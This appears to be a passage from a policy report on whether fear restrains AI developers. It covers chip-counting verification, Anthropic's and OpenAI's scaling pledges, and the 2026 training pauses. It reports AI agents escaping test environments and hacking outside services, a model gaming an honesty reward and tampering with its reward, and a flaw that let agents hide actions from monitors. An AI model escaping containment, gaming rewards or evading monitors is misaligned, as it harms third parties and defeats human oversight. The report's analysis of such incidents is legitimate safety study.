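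The record supports that doubt, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union even while it had the only atomic bombs. Covert sabotage has been more common. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's equipment for enriching uranium. But such sabotage usually delays a programme without ending it, and may prompt the victim to hide its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if AI makes computer systems much harder to break into, bombing would be the only threat left. A false report about a data centre could then start a war between nuclear powers.

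### Counting chips

An agreement would be safer than sabotage if each side could check the other's compliance. Many proposals treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them, and a large share comes from Taiwan, so counting could start at a few places. Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tracking chip shipments and inventories and adding features that let a chip report its location, though mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states.

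Counting chips would not show what their owners were doing with them. A data centre that answers customers' questions may also be able to train a dangerous system, the same difficulty the consultants of 1946 had with uranium plants. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that an AI inspector could examine a company's code and report only whether it had kept to the rules, though they admit this is speculative. The inspector would serve the same purpose as the neutron measurements under the 1987 missile treaty, but those relied on well-understood physics, whereas both governments would have to trust the software.

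Inspections could also help an attacker, as the Soviet Union had reason to fear in 1946. A full register of data centres would give saboteurs a list of targets, so a government that expected attacks under the scheme Hendrycks and colleagues describe would have a reason to leave some centres out.

The amount of uranium in a bomb could not fall very far, because a chain reaction needs a minimum quantity, but the number of chips needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. Someone who steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. Counting chips would therefore give less warning every year, even if nobody cheated on the count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced AI without large data centres. They also note that there are few concrete proposals for punishing a country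 that breaks an agreement, beyond severe economic sanctions.

A limit on large data centres could still work for some years. Governments would have to use that time to make progress on alignment or find something else they could count.

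## What AI developers and governments have done about dangers they name

No treaty or law limited how fast companies could develop AI in 2026, so most of the restraint that year came from the developers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American companies, each paused some of their training that summer after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. The pauses lasted between 11 days and several weeks. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had withdrawn a broader promise to pause, arguing that its rivals might not pause too.

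### Promises that mention rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models advance faster than the company's safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each would need to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had therefore set a threshold in advance, as Kent advised physicists to do, but based it on what a model could do rather than on a probability of catastrophe.

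Anthropic could always rewrite the policy that contained its pledge, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". If one company stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

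This argument goes further than the similar one that persuaded Truman in 1950. The Joint Chiefs claimed that American restraint would prevent nothing, whereas Anthropic claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe. For that to be true, Anthropic must be more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and the good its safety research does must outweigh the harm it causes by competing and so speeding up other developers. Both may be true, but outsiders can't easily check either, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing them.

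The new policy still contains promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added a clause about competitors to its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Company | Situation | What the company promises |
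|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
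| Anthropic | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| OpenAI | A competitor releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | Nothing definite, since it "may adjust" its own requirements |

Anthropic has made two promises to delay, both conditional. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, when restraint is hardest.

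Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to this choice, because in the model only a firm with a lead makes everyone safer by slowing down alone. But Anthropic has not defined how large a lead would be "significant", and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If it goes ahead partly because rivals are creating the same danger anyway, it must publish that reasoning and get approval from its board and from a separate trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

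OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before changing its requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". According to Fortune (2025), the clause still drew criticism. The test of overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may seem to add little to the total, like one more atmospheric nuclear test. But OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and in the summer of 2026 it made its requirements stricter.

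### Two companies pause in August

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running programs and using other software) broke out of a controlled environment where OpenAI was testing them. They hacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of working fairly quickly, then decided task by task what could safely resume.

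A second worry followed on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical threshold can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

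OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and monitor more of what its models were doing. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold.

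That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though the company continued to hold back some smaller experiments. In the same announcement, on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and said its safeguards were good enough for release. It limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The release began two days after the announcement.

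Reaching the Critical threshold therefore delayed Astra and limited who could use part of it, but did not stop it. The threshold called for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided when they were sufficient. Its evidence included simulated tests based on the July break-in. The company's previous model, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. But frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes this result less reassuring.

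OpenAI also began putting more resources into checking its models, and estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. This check is meaningful because a bad result is supposed to stop the work. If the monitors detect a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

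OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and it found three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems. An outside contractor had left a test environment connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

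Anthropic described its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly paused its own. It had also paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in the environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring them) that it considered riskier. Most of this training had resumed by the announcement, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

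Companies use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so while the tests were suspended, Anthropic was learning less about the danger it was trying to control. The pause makes sense only because the tests had begun to cause harm.

### Earlier pauses that nobody outside noticed

Anthropic had interrupted its work twice before the summer, according to the August announcement. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun earning rewards without completing its tasks. For example, the model piled on disclaimers to exploit a reward intended for honesty.

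In April the company froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could vet them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, and put them back only after fixing them. Around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

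An experiment suggests that these repairs mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the simulated hacking tests. The company accepts that cheating in training cannot be the only cause of such behaviour.

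Anthropic acted in February and April without being forced to by an outside victim or public scandal. But it had a commercial reason to act, because a model that cheats is a worse product, and it disclosed these steps only in August, when it needed to show that it had been careful. The steps are good evidence that a company in a race will stop to repair its training, but weaker evidence that it does so out of fear.

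### The September pause and a model OpenAI did not release

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded more broadly than it had in August. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing training, evaluation and the use of tools for all its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

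OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. The company repaired the weaknesses they had used. It said it had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while staying hidden from its monitors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, announced on 22 October that in a pilot review earlier that year they had found several new weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the announcement, so its decision to do so rested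 mainly on its own judgement.

On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, this is the clearest case that year of a company giving up something it could have sold, although a model that exceeds its instructions may also be hard to sell.

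Anthropic also paused some of its training that August, but OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models while it held back. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, the Hindustan Times and 9to5Mac reported. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with an experimental model on 21 August, according to Bloomberg. On 1 September, the day after describing its pauses, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. During OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

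These releases show that OpenAI was willing to lose time while competitors were releasing models. They don't show that competitors exploited the pauses, because each company had probably trained its new model well beforehand. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, which is not trivial when the leading companies are only months apart. Neither was long enough to test whether OpenAI would keep holding back once a competitor had clearly overtaken it.

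### How much of this was restraint?

The table sorts the companies' actions by the four kinds of restraint and applies the three tests for crediting fear.

| Action in 2026 | Kind of restraint | Could the company have gone on? | Did it give the danger as its reason at the time? | Is there a cheaper explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training, February | Delaying | Yes | Not in public until August | Cheating makes a worse product |
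| Anthropic freezes its training environments, April | Delaying, paying to check | Yes | Not in public until August | Broken tasks waste training |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Delaying, paying to check | Yes | Yes | Legal liability for more break-ins |
| Anthropic pauses tests and some training, August | Delaying, paying to check | Yes | Yes | Legal liability for more break-ins |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking abilities, September | Limiting | Yes | Yes | Blame for customers' attacks |
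| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Delaying, paying to check | Yes | Yes | Liability, and pressure from lawmakers |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Delaying or stopping a release | Probably | Only in press reports | An unreliable product |

All of these actions probably pass the first test, because the companies had the money, computers and staff to continue, and in each case they soon did. The evidence for the second test comes from organisations with a reputation to protect. It is still better than in most of the nuclear cases, because the companies published dated explanations within weeks, whereas Compton's and Speer's accounts appeared more than a decade after the event.

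The third test is the hardest because every action has a plausible explanation other than fear of catastrophe, though that explanation is not always sufficient. None of the actions ended a line of research. The companies mostly took time to repair their safeguards and then returned to the same work.

### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic said in its August announcement that a company can pace itself by putting safety ahead of speed, but that pacing a whole industry requires rules that also bind its competitors. Some of the company's leaders and many of its employees had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which called for more coordination of this kind. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for such coordination as soon as possible.

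On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued that AI was beginning to help build its own successors, which could make progress much faster, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed what a misaligned system might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent that time on alignment.

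He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

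Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators would check each company, and they could also help companies verify what their rivals are doing. Rivals would then learn of secret racing sooner, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the evaluators would have to report how fast a company was advancing as well as how carefully.

Amodei's second condition for restraint was that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed further restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. This makes the proposal easier for Americans to accept but gives China little reason to join, since it would have to accept second place in exchange for a safer race. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

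Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman committed his company to one step, and Musk named no policy. ETV Bharat, an Indian news service, reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. In his view, each company can decide for itself when to wait.

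That view is reasonable for dangers a company can see in its own tests and fix alone. It does not address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping the 2023 pledge, that a company may be unwilling to wait if its competitors won't.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so it is a mistake to ask only whether to build it. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this belief allows Anthropic to race towards superintelligence while trying to set an example. If Anthropic's standards are still far too low, its example makes competitors somewhat more careful but also encourages them to race.

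The objection applies to any company that tries to make a race safer by leading it. It would be much weaker if the industry would race just as fast without Anthropic, but nobody has a good way to find out whether it would.

### How governments answered

President Trump refused to slow AI development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman responded by suggesting Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Chinese reactions were also negative. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei supported tighter chip controls. Each government could cite the other as a reason to refuse, whether or not the two were racing to superintelligence.

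Members of Congress wanted to go further than the president. In August, lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Representative Ted Lieu's website. In November another Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of superintelligence. Wang had told Trump in 2025 that America must win the AI war.

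On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. They cannot be sued for breaking the accord, and it sets no limit on what they may build or how quickly. It promises what this report calls checks, and the auditors could be useful if they publish what they find.

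After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also planned a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China welcomed the talks as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

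By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said in a speech that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the dialogue's purpose but did not mention any session that had taken place, so it is unclear whether officials held the exchange due by November.

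The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control", which is a broader and less specific aim.

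The two governments left the military agreement out of every written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement is also very hard to verify, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. It concerns how armies use AI, so it would not slow the development of more capable systems. In Shenzhen, Trump said of AI that "we have to be careful", but he opposed any international rules that might stifle it. Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

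So by the end of November, neither government had restrained its own AI development. The incident channel could still do some good, because a prompt warning might keep one side from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. The two governments probably agreed to it because it requires neither country to give up anything it values.

### What made the companies stop?

Observed harm seems to have influenced the companies more than predictions of catastrophe did. Leading developers had warned for years that AI might escape human control but kept training it. They paused within weeks of learning that their systems had broken into other people's computers. The pauses also closely matched what had gone wrong. OpenAI first stopped work in which models could run code or reach the internet and let some smaller training continue, which suggests it was fixing a particular failure. Similarly,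 the fallout accident at the Castle Bravo nuclear test did more than calculations to make governments consider limits on testing.

The 7 August announcement about Astra is the best evidence that a predicted danger can restrain a developer. OpenAI halted some internal work on the model because of what tests suggested it might be able to do, although Astra had harmed nobody and, OpenAI later said, had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the prediction was specific and short-term, and the company was already dealing with a real break-in by another of its models. It is hard to know how OpenAI would have reacted to the same test results in June.

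Sceptics offer a commercial explanation for calls to slow down. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains from any agreement that freezes everyone's position, and investors may want to hear that a company has its products under control. Karpf's main objection is that the industry should not be left to regulate itself, even if Amodei is sincere.

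The commercial motive fits the calls for joint slowing better than it fits the pauses, because a leader that stops alone risks losing its lead. Karpf thought OpenAI, which paused more widely, was already losing to Anthropic. OpenAI also described its new security work as a source of "great cost and delays" to research. That is the company's own assessment, but stopping its most important training for weeks must have set it back somewhat.

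Legal motives explain more, because a company whose software breaks into other organisations faces lawsuits and possibly criminal investigations. It would have good reason to switch the software off even if nobody there had worried about human extinction. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of OpenAI and its competitors in August. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could file a complaint.

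But the same break-ins would have produced both liability and fear, so the two are not really rival explanations. Avoiding lawsuits required the companies to secure their systems, but it did not obviously require OpenAI to demand stronger evidence that its models were aligned before restarting its largest run, or Anthropic to train a deliberately misaligned model to find out how the behaviour arises. These steps suggest that at least some people in both companies were thinking about worse accidents than those that had just happened. Most likely, the incidents forced the companies to stop, liability made stopping urgent, and fear of something larger influenced what they did during the pause.

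A clearer test of whether fear restrains developers would be a case in which a company withheld a profitable, reliable model because of a predicted danger, with no recent accident and no outsiders watching. No case the companies disclosed in 2026 quite fits. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but it had failed its tests, and OpenAI shelved it during a pause caused by an accident.

Accidents may also have counted for more than predictions because a company can act on a prediction only if its tests provide one. In a later study of its own incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It learned of the problem from what its models had already done. Anthropic has since added tests for the same behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour remains hard to find in advance.
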